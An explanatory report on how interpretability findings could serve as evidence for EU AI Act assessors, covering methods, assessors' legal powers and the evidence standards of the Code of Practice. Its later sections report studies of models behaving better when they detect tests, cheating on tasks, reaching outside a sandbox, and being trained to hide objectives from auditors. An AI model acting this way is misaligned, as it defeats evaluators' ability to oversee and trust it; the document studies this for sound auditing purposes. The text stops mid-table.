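# Interpretability findings as evidence for AI regulators: what a submission needs and how it can be checked

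## What the evidence package is and what goes into it

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model as it turns an input into an output. Researchers examine the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed during training, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes for each input. From these they try to work out what information the model has extracted and which of its parts produce a given behaviour. An interpretability finding is a claim about the model's internals, whereas most tests of AI systems measure only outputs.

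Suppose a company has studied its own model in this way and believes it has learned something relevant to safety or to the law. It may have found that a recruitment tool doesn't use applicants' sex, or that a chatbot behaves well in safety tests partly because it detects them. For an official to rely on the finding, the official needs an evidence package, which consists of the claim, the analyses behind it, the data and code, and the records that tie all of these to one particular model. A chart and a paragraph of commentary are not enough. The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI products on the EU market, provides a concrete legal setting for this problem.

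### The parties and the two files

The provider is the company or public body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system for work, such as an employer that buys a recruitment tool. Both definitions come from Article 3 of the Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows them as they stand after the July 2026 amendments.

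Three kinds of assessor may examine what a provider submits. A notified body is an independent organisation, designated under EU law, that decides whether a product meets the legal requirements. It assesses only some of the systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) explains that providers show conformity either through their own internal control or through a notified body. If a provider uses internal control, the first official to read the file may be from a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products already on sale. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products.

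Outside auditors have no such official role. Their reports can go into the package, but the assessor makes the legal decision. Auditors are valuable because they are independent. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines an "independent external" evaluator, for its own purposes, as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and reaches conclusions free of the provider's control.

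For a high-risk system, the package would go into the technical documentation, which the provider uses to show that the system complies with the Act. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, including the system's general logic, design choices, known limitations, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

The corresponding file for the most capable general-purpose models is the Model Report. Providers that sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance, send this report to the AI Office. The report mainly justifies in detail why it is acceptable to run the model's systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

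Neither file has a heading for interpretability. Annex IV has no entry for analyses of activations. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include question sets, benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) but not interpretability, although the Code does provide for evaluators to receive activations and gradients where appropriate. A provider therefore has to decide where in the file a finding belongs and what it is meant to support.

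### What analysts measure and what they infer

Five methods produce most of the findings a provider might submit. The examples that follow use a hypothetical recruitment tool, built on a language model, that reads job applications and recommends whom to invite. All the figures are invented.

A probe is a small classifier that analysts train to read a concept from a model's activations. They might delete names and pronouns from 2,000 applications, run the texts through the model, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe on half of them to tell women's applications from men's. If the probe then sorts the other half with 90% accuracy, the analysts have measured only that accuracy. They infer from it that the layer holds information about sex in a form that a simple classifier can pick up. A probe cannot show whether the model's recommendations depend on that information. Lan,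 Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, identify confusing correlation with causation as the characteristic pitfall of probing and recommend following a probe with an intervention on the model. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the model lacks the information, since a different classifier or another layer might have succeeded.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that analysts train to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The analysts then read the texts that activate a feature and name it. One feature in the recruitment tool might respond to "maternity cover", "returned to work in 2021" and "two years at home with my son", and an analyst might label it "career break for childcare". The activation strengths are measured, but the label is a judgement, and the examples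 that suggested it are a poor test of it. A feature can fail to activate on cases its label covers because a narrower feature activates instead, a failure that researchers call absorption. Lan and colleagues therefore advise checking recall, the share of all true cases on which the feature activates. Recall matters to an assessor if the provider uses the feature as an alarm, because the feature may be inactive even when there is something to flag.

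With activation patching, analysts change the model's internal state and watch the output. They start from two inputs that differ in one respect. Here the two could be the same application with one line altered, so that the entry for 2019–2021 reads "sales assistant" in the clean version and "parental leave" in the corrupted one ("corrupted" is the field's term and implies no fault in the text). The analyst runs the model on both and stores the activations from the clean run. Then comes a second run on the corrupted input, in which the analyst overwrites the activation of a single component, k, with its value from the clean run. The score for k is the resulting change in some metric F of the output:

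Δ_F(k) = F(M_k(x_corr)) − F(M(x_corr))

Here M(x_corr) is the ordinary run on the corrupted input, and M_k(x_corr) is the run with the patch at k. Suppose F is the model's raw score (logit) for "invite" minus its raw score for "reject", and F is 2.0 on the clean application and 0.5 on the corrupted one. Component k might be an attention head, which carries information from one position in the text to another. If patching it raises F from 0.5 to 1.7, then Δ_F(k) is 1.2, which is 80% of the 1.5 gap between the clean and corrupted scores.

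The measured value, 1.2, applies to that pair of inputs and that metric. Analysts usually infer from it that the head contributes to the penalty for parental leave. Lan and colleagues caution that a badly chosen corrupted input can push the activations outside the model's normal range and produce spurious scores, and that switching from logits to probabilities can change how components rank in importance.

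An analyst who repeats the patching for every component gets a shortlist, and from that can propose a circuit: a subset of the model's components and connections that is supposed to produce the behaviour. In the recruitment tool it might consist of nine attention heads that pick up the words "parental leave" and pass them on to the point where the model forms its recommendation. The measurement is now a comparison. Write F_D(M, C) for the mismatch between the circuit C and the full model M over a dataset D. A small mismatch suggests that the nine heads are enough to reproduce the penalty. To find out whether all nine are needed, the analyst removes them one at a time and checks that the fit gets worse each time:

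F_D(M, C without k) > F_D(M, C), for every k in C

A circuit with high patching scores can still fail this check, and one that passes may not be unique. Lan and colleagues cite work by Méloux and others arguing that several distinct circuits can match the same behaviour equally well. The claim "these nine heads reproduce the penalty" is therefore safer to submit than "this is how the model arrives at the penalty".

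Steering means adding or removing a direction in the activations, a pattern across many of the numbers, to change what the model does. For a chatbot, analysts might find a direction that is stronger when a prompt looks like a safety test. They subtract it, run the test again, and see the rate of harmful answers rise from 1% to 4%. From this measured change, they infer that the direction represents something like "this is a test" and that the chatbot's good conduct depends partly on it. But subtracting any direction of that size may damage the model and make its answers worse. Comparing the result with the effect of subtracting random directions of equal size helps to distinguish between these explanations. Steering effects can also weaken on inputs unlike those on which the analysts developed them, so Lan and colleagues recommend tests on diverse benchmarks.

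### From a raw result to a legal conclusion

A submission can run together four statements that need different support. The raw result is what the instruments recorded. The interpretation is what the analyst takes it to mean about the model. The claim about the system concerns the product that people will use, and the legal conclusion is that this product, or its provider, meets a requirement. The two hypothetical cases look like this when a provider writes the statements out separately:

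| | Recruitment tool (technical documentation) | General-purpose chatbot (Model Report) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw result | Removing the direction that the probe reads as sex changes recommendation scores by less than 1% on 2,000 applications | Removing the "this is a test" direction raises harmful answers from 1% to 4% |
| Interpretation | The scores hardly depend on what the model has extracted about sex | The model behaves better when it detects a test |
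| Claim about the system | The product does not disadvantage women | In real use, harmful answers will stay below 5% |
| Legal conclusion | The system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems | The provider has shown that the systemic risk is acceptable |

Each row goes beyond the one above it, so it can be wrong even when the one above is right. In the recruitment case, the raw result may be accurate but the interpretation wrong if the model encodes sex in a second direction that the probe missed. The claim may still be false when the interpretation is right. A tool that marks down every career break will disadvantage women, who take more of them, even if nothing inside the model represents sex. The product may also contain a keyword filter outside the model, which an analysis of activations would not detect.

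Careful researchers have already made mistakes when interpreting their results. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because their experimental methods differed. An assessor who received only one of the two studies would have had no reason to doubt it.

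A legal requirement is usually too broad for any single test. Buscemi and colleagues break the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into smaller ones and give each a method of verification. They separate tests, which examine how a system performs, from controls, which examine processes and safeguards, and they sort both by whether they target the data, model, processes or final product. For example, they list a test of whether the model's confidence scores match its actual performance under accuracy, and a check that an operator can take over at any time under human oversight. An interpretability finding comes from a test of the model. It might be relevant to the confidence scores, but activation data cannot establish that an operator can take over. Buscemi and colleagues present their breakdown as one traceable reading of the law and allow for others, so a provider also has to state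 which reading it has adopted. Similarly, for general-purpose models, even full adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

The four statements need different people to check them. A technician with the right access can rerun an experiment and confirm the raw result, but checking the interpretation requires a specialist in interpretability. The claim about the system needs someone who knows the whole product and its users, and the assessor is responsible for the legal conclusion. If the provider combines all four in one sentence ("our analysis shows that the tool is non-discriminatory"), none of these people can tell which part they should check.

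The package therefore has to set out each statement separately and supply the material needed to test it. The Code offers a starting list. Samwald and colleagues define reproducibility as the ability to obtain consistent evaluation results from the same input data, computational techniques, code and conditions. They suggest that a provider can show it by securely giving the AI Office its data, code, documentation of methods and details of the computing environment. They wrote this for model evaluations in general, and interpretability work requires more. The package must include the probe or autoencoder, since a reader cannot interpret a statement about feature 4,112 of an autoencoder without having that autoencoder. It must also include the input pairs used for patching, the metric, the thresholds, and the runs that failed or gave contrary results. A manifest, which is a signed list, links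 these parts by identifying the exact model, data, code and settings behind each result.

### An explanation of one decision

The Act provides separately for rejected applicants who want to know what the recruitment tool did. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer, here the employer, must give the explanation, not the provider.

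An explanation of this kind and a finding about the model cannot replace each other. Removing a direction may barely change the average score over 2,000 applications, but that does not explain why one applicant was rejected, since her score may be among the few that changed a lot. A correct explanation of her rejection also does not show how the tool treats everyone else. The two serve different purposes as well. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, insists that what people learn under Article 86 must enable them to challenge the decision effectively. An assessor needs evidence general enough to cover the product and detailed enough to check.

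### Three views of what such findings are worth

People disagree about what an assessor should do with this kind of package. Some think providers should submit interpretability findings as evidence in their own right, because the findings can reveal things about a model that tests of its outputs miss. Others think assessors can't yet rely on the findings, because the methods depend too much on the analyst's choices and the field has no settled standard for checking the results. A third view is that the findings belong only inside a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use, because other evidence there can support the conclusion if a finding proves wrong.

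## What assessors can ask for under current law

Assessors have only the powers that the law gives them, and those powers differ widely. A notified body that certifies a face-recognition system may have to exhaust every other way of checking it before seeing the model's weights. But the AI Office can require a chatbot's developer to give it the same access that the developer's own engineers have.

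### Who examines a high-risk system, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, such as biometrics, education, recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Annex I lists EU product laws. An AI system comes under that annex if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party check before sale. The classification also determines who examines the technical documentation:

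| Kind of system | Who examines it before sale | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1) | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards and chooses to assess the system itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Other Annex III uses, including recruitment | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product names | 2 August 2028 |

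Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

The dates come from the July 2026 amendments, reproduced in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that maintains a public copy of the Act. A system already on the market on the relevant date must meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The amendments also moved the law on machinery to Section B of Annex I, where only a few of the Act's articles apply, so the Act no longer requires technical documentation for AI in machinery.

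The provider of the recruitment tool therefore assesses its own product. It checks its quality management system, documentation and development process against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and keeps the file for ten years in case an authority requests it. An interpretability finding in that file might go unread outside the company until somebody complains.

### Where a finding fits in the technical documentation

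Three points of Annex IV come close to requiring interpretability findings. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the annex, point 2(b) covers the system's general logic, the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions, the objective that the designers set for the system, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The last item suits a credit-scoring formula with twelve weights, because the provider can explain what each weight does. A language model has billions of parameters, and hardly any of them can be explained individually.

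A provider could read "parameters" as the settings its designers chose, such as the score above which the tool recommends an invitation. It could also read the phrase as a request to explain which parts of the model matter, in which case a circuit analysis would be a reasonable answer. Annex IV does not require the second reading, and it requires each item only "as applicable" to the system.

Point 2(e) requires the provider to assess what human oversight the system needs, including technical measures that help deployers interpret its outputs. This is because Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.

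To "interpret" the output in this sense, a recruiter who sees "62: do not invite" only has to know what 62 means and when to distrust it. Known error rates and a clear description of the scale may be enough, and the recruiter doesn't need to know which attention heads produced the score. An interpretability finding can still help the provider show that its oversight measures work. For example, if the tool highlights the passages that supposedly lowered an applicant's score, activation patching can test whether they did.

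The most natural place for a finding is point 2(g) of Annex IV, on validation and testing. It covers the test procedures and data, the metrics for accuracy, robustness and compliance with other requirements, "potentially discriminatory impacts", the test logs, and all test reports, dated and signed. The invented result from the recruitment tool, in which removing the direction for sex changes scores by less than 1%, is arguably a test of discriminatory impact. If so, a provider that trained six probes and filed only the one with a reassuring result would be leaving out test reports. It might reply that the other five were exploratory research rather than tests, and Annex IV doesn't distinguish between the two.

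Article 86 does not require the provider to add anything to the file, because the employer has the duty to explain an individual decision. But it affects the provider indirectly. An employer must understand the tool to explain its role in a rejection, and that understanding depends largely on the instructions for use that Article 13 requires.

All this assumes that the provider can inspect its model's internals. Many companies build products on another developer's language model through an interface that returns only text, so they have no activations to probe. The amended Article 25(4) requires the two companies to specify in a written agreement the information and technical access that the product's provider needs to comply fully with the Act, and the amendments make breaches of this duty punishable by fines. But a provider can complete Annex IV without any interpretability work, so the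 model's developer has a good argument that full compliance doesn't require access to activations.

Data protection law can also make some evidence harder to check. To train a probe for ethnicity, religion or health, analysts need examples labelled with those characteristics, which EU law treats as special categories of personal data. Sex is not a special category. A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process special-category data to detect and correct bias, provided this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do. Other parties may not have access to the data, and the provider must delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Both conditions make it harder for someone else to rerun the analysis. Article 4a contains no express exception for assessors, and it is unclear how it interacts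 with their right to see data sets.

### What a notified body can demand

Suppose a provider sells a system that compares faces at a stadium entrance with photographs of banned supporters. The provider has not applied harmonised standards, so a notified body must examine the technical documentation. The documentation includes an interpretability finding that match scores hardly change when analysts remove the direction a probe uses to predict skin tone. The provider infers that the system treats dark-skinned and light-skinned visitors alike.

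The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the notified body's powers, which widen step by step. Under point 4.3, the body examines the documentation and, where relevant and only as far as its tasks require, receives full access to the training, validation and testing data sets. It could check, for instance, whether the training set contained enough dark-skinned faces. It is less clear that point 4.3 covers the images used to train the probe, because they belong to the analysis rather than the product's development.

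Point 4.4 fills that gap by allowing the body to require further evidence or further tests. It could demand the probe's training images, results from other layers, or a comparison with the effect of removing random directions. It could also ask for something simpler, such as the rate of false matches for each skin tone. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the body, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. It can count false matches with only photographs and a working copy of the system, but repeating the interpretability experiment would involve changing the model's activations, which requires access to the model.

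Point 4.5 gives the body access to "the training and trained models of the AI system, including its relevant parameters", but only if access is necessary to assess conformity, all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and the body gives reasons for its request. Intellectual property and trade secret law continues to apply.

This order matters for the view that providers should file findings as evidence in their own right. If the false-match rates settle the question, the body doesn't need the weights and cannot demand them. It then never checks the finding, which contributes little to the decision. If the rates don't settle the question, the burden is on the body to show why before it can test the finding independently. This second case is the important one, because interpretability is supposed to be most useful where tests of outputs fall short.

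Under point 4.4, the notified body could choose its own photographs and require the provider to repeat the experiment on them. That would show whether the result holds on inputs the provider didn't select, but the body would have to trust the provider to run the experiment as described. Point 5.2 gives the body access to the premises where the provider develops and tests its systems, which might allow its staff to watch the experiment. A provider can also offer access to the model voluntarily, since Annex VII limits only what the body can compel. A provider that relies heavily on a finding without giving access to the model risks leaving the body unconvinced.

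### What a market surveillance authority can demand

A market surveillance authority will probably be the first official body to read the recruitment tool's submission. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 74* sets out the authority's powers. It gets full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets, where relevant and as far as its tasks require. It can also obtain source code on a reasoned request if the code is necessary for assessing conformity and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

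Article 74 mentions source code but not parameters, whereas Annex VII mentions parameters explicitly. The difference matters for neural networks because the code that runs a language model is largely generic, and most of what distinguishes one model from another is in the weights. An authority with only the code could not repeat any probing or patching experiment. General EU law on product surveillance may help, since it lets authorities require technical data about a product, inspect premises unannounced, and acquire samples and reverse-engineer them. However, it is debatable whether "technical data" includes a model's weights.

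Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the requirements that an authority would enforce against a recruitment tool start to apply sixteen months later. Once they do, the file may also reach national bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. The amended Article 77 lets these bodies obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority. An equality body that read the finding about sex could then ask whether women actually receive fewer invitations, which the finding alone doesn't show.

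If the same company develops the language model and the recruitment tool, the AI Office takes the national authority's place. The amended Article 75 makes the Office solely responsible for most systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The Office may order these companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. The amendments do not restrict these orders to a last resort, whereas Article 74 does so for access to source code.

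### What the AI Office can demand for general-purpose models

The AI Office usually starts examining a general-purpose model by looking at documents. Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that the Act requires from the model's provider, and any other information needed to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, either to investigate systemic risks or to assess compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The AI Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. Under Article 92, a request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing.

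These enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses access, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act mentions interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The details come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) records as in force since 10 August 2026. Under Article 2 of this regulation, access may include the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure, and the ability "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". It may extend to every level of access the provider's employees have.

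The list covers what the methods in the previous section need, although it names no research method. Training a probe requires reading activations, which are part of the system's state, and patching or steering a model requires modifying them. If the chatbot's developer reports that removing the "this is a test" direction raises harmful answers from 1% to 4%, the AI Office can seek access to remove that direction itself or try a different one. It may also require the developer to disable logging that would record the evaluation, so the developer can't see which directions or prompts the evaluators are trying.

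The requested access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. Annex VII's requirement to exhaust all other reasonable means has no counterpart here, although an evaluation of compliance does presuppose that documents were insufficient. The AI Office is thus in a much better legal position to check an interpretability finding than a notified body or a national authority, but staffing is a separate matter. In a statement published with the Code of Practice, the chairs of the group that drafted its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

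A finding can also count against the provider that files it. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement to do this. A developer's own report that its chatbot behaves worse when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested could contribute to such a finding. Developers might therefore do less of this research. They might also report it less openly, though the fines for incomplete answers discourage that.

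### What the Code requires of the evidence

The Code, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets a standard for the evidence in a Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, the provider must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and must state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Interpretability findings are well suited to meeting the second requirement. The chatbot's developer might write that its justification fails if the direction no longer separates tests from ordinary use, for example after further training.

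Measure 7.3 requires all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with an account of how the provider ran and scored each evaluation. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each one. Five is very few for a rare behaviour. If the steered chatbot gives a harmful answer 4% of the time, the probability that five random samples contain none is

0.96⁵ ≈ 0.82

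The AI Office would need about 74 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It can ask for a sufficiently large number later. But the samples contain only inputs and outputs, so even with a thousand, the AI Office could not tell whether the developer had measured the activations correctly.

An interpretability analysis can count as a "model evaluation" under the Code, which defines the term broadly as a technique for assessing systemic risk and gives an open-ended list of examples. If a provider uses such an analysis to support its justification, the analysis should therefore meet the standard in Appendix 3.1, which requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, all explained in the glossary.

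Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the setting of the evaluation and free from flaws in the method. A provider may show it through large enough samples, tests of statistical significance, controls for confounding variables, separate training and test data, and repeated runs under varied conditions. Take the steering result again. If the developers used 100 prompts in each condition, the rise from 1% to 4% means one harmful answer against four. Suppose steering made no difference, so that each of the five harmful answers was equally likely to occur in either condition. The probability of a split at least as uneven as four to one would be

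2 × (5 + 1) / 2⁵ = 12/32 ≈ 0.38

A difference of this size would then arise by chance more than a third of the time. With 1,000 prompts in each condition, the same percentages mean 10 harmful answers against 40, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in ten thousand attempts. A report that gives only "from 1% to 4%" omits the number of prompts, which determines how strong the evidence is. Even with a larger sample, the comparison with random directions would still be necessary.

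External validity means that the results represent the model's behaviour outside the evaluation. The provider may show it by documenting the test environment, how diverse it is, and how it differs from real use. This is hard for the chatbot's developer, who claims that harmful answers will stay below 5% in real use but tested the model on prompts that it may recognise as tests. Steering is an attempt to get round that problem, but it removes a direction from the model, and people will use the model with that direction intact. The developer therefore has to argue, with evidence, that the steered model in a test resembles the ordinary model in real use.

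Under the Code's glossary, reproducibility "may be shown" in ways such as reproduction by independent third parties, successful peer review, or the secure transfer of data and code to the AI Office. None of these is compulsory, so a signatory could in principle rely on peer review, which doesn't normally involve rerunning the experiments.

Under Appendix 3.4, what evaluators receive must include, as appropriate, the model's activations, gradients and logits, and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. They must also have enough computing power for repeated runs and enough time, which for most risks and methods means at least 20 business days, as appropriate. The same applies to independent external evaluators. Signatories must generally involve them unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the search for a qualified evaluator fails. An outside team could therefore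 repeat an interpretability experiment before the AI Office has read the Model Report, and any available report from that team goes into the file.

### Do the rules prescribe a method?

The rules require information about how a system works, but none of the provisions above requires a probe, a circuit or any other interpretability method. Annex IV requires a description of the system's general logic, Article 13 requires outputs that deployers can interpret, and the Code lists a lack of explainability or transparency among the possible sources of systemic risk. The Code's glossary also mentions reasoning traces that represent the model's "inner workings" as one way to show internal validity. The rules do not include a test for deciding whether an account of a system's internal workings is correct.

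The Code could eventually require interpretability without any change to its wording. It requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", which it defines as being at the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. If interpretability became the leading way to find out whether a model behaves differently when tested, a signatory that ignored it would struggle to defend its evaluations. That argument is weak while researchers disagree about whether the methods are reliable.

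Harmonised standards could provide the missing test for high-risk systems. In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Interpretability wasn't one of the ten, but a standard on transparency could cover it. Under point 7 of Annex IV, a provider that has applied no harmonised standard must describe in detail the solutions it adopted instead. An interpretability finding could form part of that description, but the provider would have to persuade the assessor that the method was sound, with no presumption in its favour.

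The US Food and Drug Administration has proposed a way to decide how much evidence an AI model needs. Under its draft guidance of January 2025, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, a company first defines the question the model is meant to answer and the model's "context of use", meaning its specific role in answering that question. The company then assesses the model's risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. It plans evidence to match that risk, carries out the plan, documents the results and judges whether the model is adequate for that use.

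One example in the guidance is a drug with a life-threatening side effect. A model predicts which trial participants are at low risk, and those participants go home after their dose instead of staying for observation. The model has great influence on this decision and its mistakes could be fatal, so the evidence for it must be strong. If everyone stayed in hospital regardless of the prediction, the same model would need much less evidence.

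The approach carries over easily to interpretability findings. If a finding only adds detail to a full set of behavioural tests, it has little influence on the assessor's decision, and a modest amount of checking may suffice. A finding that a provider offers as a reason to omit a test has a great deal of influence. The Code already applies a similar principle by making the degree of scrutiny proportionate to the systemic risk. Annex IV gives much less guidance because it has one list for every high-risk system, qualified by the words "as applicable".

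An official decision that relied on an interpretability finding would show providers how assessors apply these rules in practice. The EU has had little time to produce one. The requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models had been in force for only two months by early October 2026. Before it can impose a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Decisions by notified bodies may also be hard to learn from, because Annex VII requires the body to send its reasoned decision to the provider but doesn't require anyone to publish it.

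## The case for filing interpretability findings as evidence in their own right

Supporters of this view want assessors to give interpretability findings their own weight, alongside output test results. They have two main arguments. One is that output tests only sample a model's behaviour, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently when it isn't being tested. The other is that auditors, certifiers and insurers need evidence about what causes a model's behaviour, in a form that others can verify.

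### When a model recognises a test

An assessor who predicts a model's conduct from a test has to assume that the model treats test prompts and ordinary prompts alike. Suppose instead that it recognises a share q of the test prompts as a test. It gives harmful answers at rate a when it recognises one and at rate b when it doesn't. The test then records the rate

h = q·a + (1 − q)·b

With invented figures of q = 0.9, a = 1% and b = 10%, h is 1.9%. If the model hardly ever suspects a test in ordinary use, its users will see a rate close to 10%, about five times the reported one. A larger test would only measure the 1.9% more precisely. More realistic prompts would help by lowering q, but the developer has to know q to tell whether they are realistic enough.

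A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it suspects a test, and testers can count those cases. Supporters of white-box evidence hope to also count the cases where the model suspects a test but doesn't write it down. They also hope to estimate b by removing the "this is a test" direction, as in the chatbot example.

There is evidence that a and b can differ. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, edited the reasoning of OpenAI's models. The models took covert actions more often when the researchers removed statements of test awareness, and less often when they added them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts a model to cheat, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.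 With that line, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

Both experiments relied only on text, so one can detect the problem without examining the model's internals. But they worked because the experimenters controlled the cue. They don't show how often a model picks up cues that nobody planted, which an assessor needs to know about an ordinary safety test.

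Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, in more than 1,800 scenarios. The tests ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. It also said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected it was being evaluated. The fall from 21% to 3.1% could therefore mean that the new model respects boundaries better or that it more often recognises when it is being tested, and a regulator couldn't tell which from the percentages alone.

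### Causal evidence for auditors, certifiers and insurers

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue in *Interpretability as Alignment* that auditors, certification bodies, insurers and corporate buyers, who have to rely on a model they did not build, need "verifiable causal evidence" about how it works. These groups increasingly supplement public regulation.

One objection to the most common explanation tools is that a developer can game them. SHAP, for example, gives each input a share of the credit for an output. A developer can arrange for SHAP to credit harmless inputs while the decision depends on a sensitive one. Activation patching is harder to dismiss as storytelling because it tests whether patching a given component changes the output as predicted, and that prediction can fail.

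Sengupta and colleagues therefore propose how each party could use interpretability. Auditors would receive tamper-proof logs that link outputs to pathways inside the model. Certifiers would repeat a standard set of interventions on every new version to confirm that a circuit still behaves as before. Insurers could examine how robust the safety-critical circuits are when estimating risk, and buyers could require traceable decisions in their contracts. Sengupta and colleagues want developers to build models out of separable modules from the start, because inspection is harder to add later.

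The position paper reports no experiment of its own. It also overstates the contrast with output tests, which it says provide no causal understanding. If a tester changes "sales assistant" to "parental leave" in a job application and the score drops, the tester has shown that the change caused the drop, without access to activations. For many questions about discrimination, this is the causal evidence an authority needs.

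Interpretability adds most when a tester can't control a cause of the model's behavior through its inputs. One such cause is whether the model represents a prompt as a test. A tester can add or remove cues but can't be certain whether the model will represent the prompt as a test, whereas an analyst with access to the activations can try to change that representation directly. The argument for causal evidence is therefore strongest for test recognition.

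### What the auditing experiments found

If internal evidence reveals things that outputs don't show, auditors with white-box tools should find more hidden behaviour than auditors without them. Researchers have tested this by training a behaviour into a model and asking others to find it.

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, ran the experiment that supporters cite most. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The result shows that an audit can uncover an objective that a model has been trained to hide. It is weaker evidence for the value of looking inside the model, because some of the study's auditing methods use only text. In one, user persona sampling, the auditor makes the model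 write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has learned not to mention as an assistant.

Four teams and one model are too few to estimate how much a particular tool contributes. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test built for that purpose. The researchers gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or faking solutions to programming problems. Some copies learned the behaviour from chat transcripts that demonstrated it and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates evasive answers, or KTO, which also penalises confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of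 instilling them and two ways of training against confession produced 56 models.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each configuration, it could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. This is a generous standard, since an assessor given ten guesses would still have to find out which one was right. The agent made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

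With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools all worked on outputs only, and each used a second model to write many varied prompts. The best of them had the model continue raw text outside the chat format and reached 58.0%. The other two reached 53.2% and 51.6%. No white-box tool did as well. Averaged over the five white-box tools, the effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

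| Source of the hidden behaviour | Training against confession | Success with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | 46.9%, against 40.2% with chat alone |
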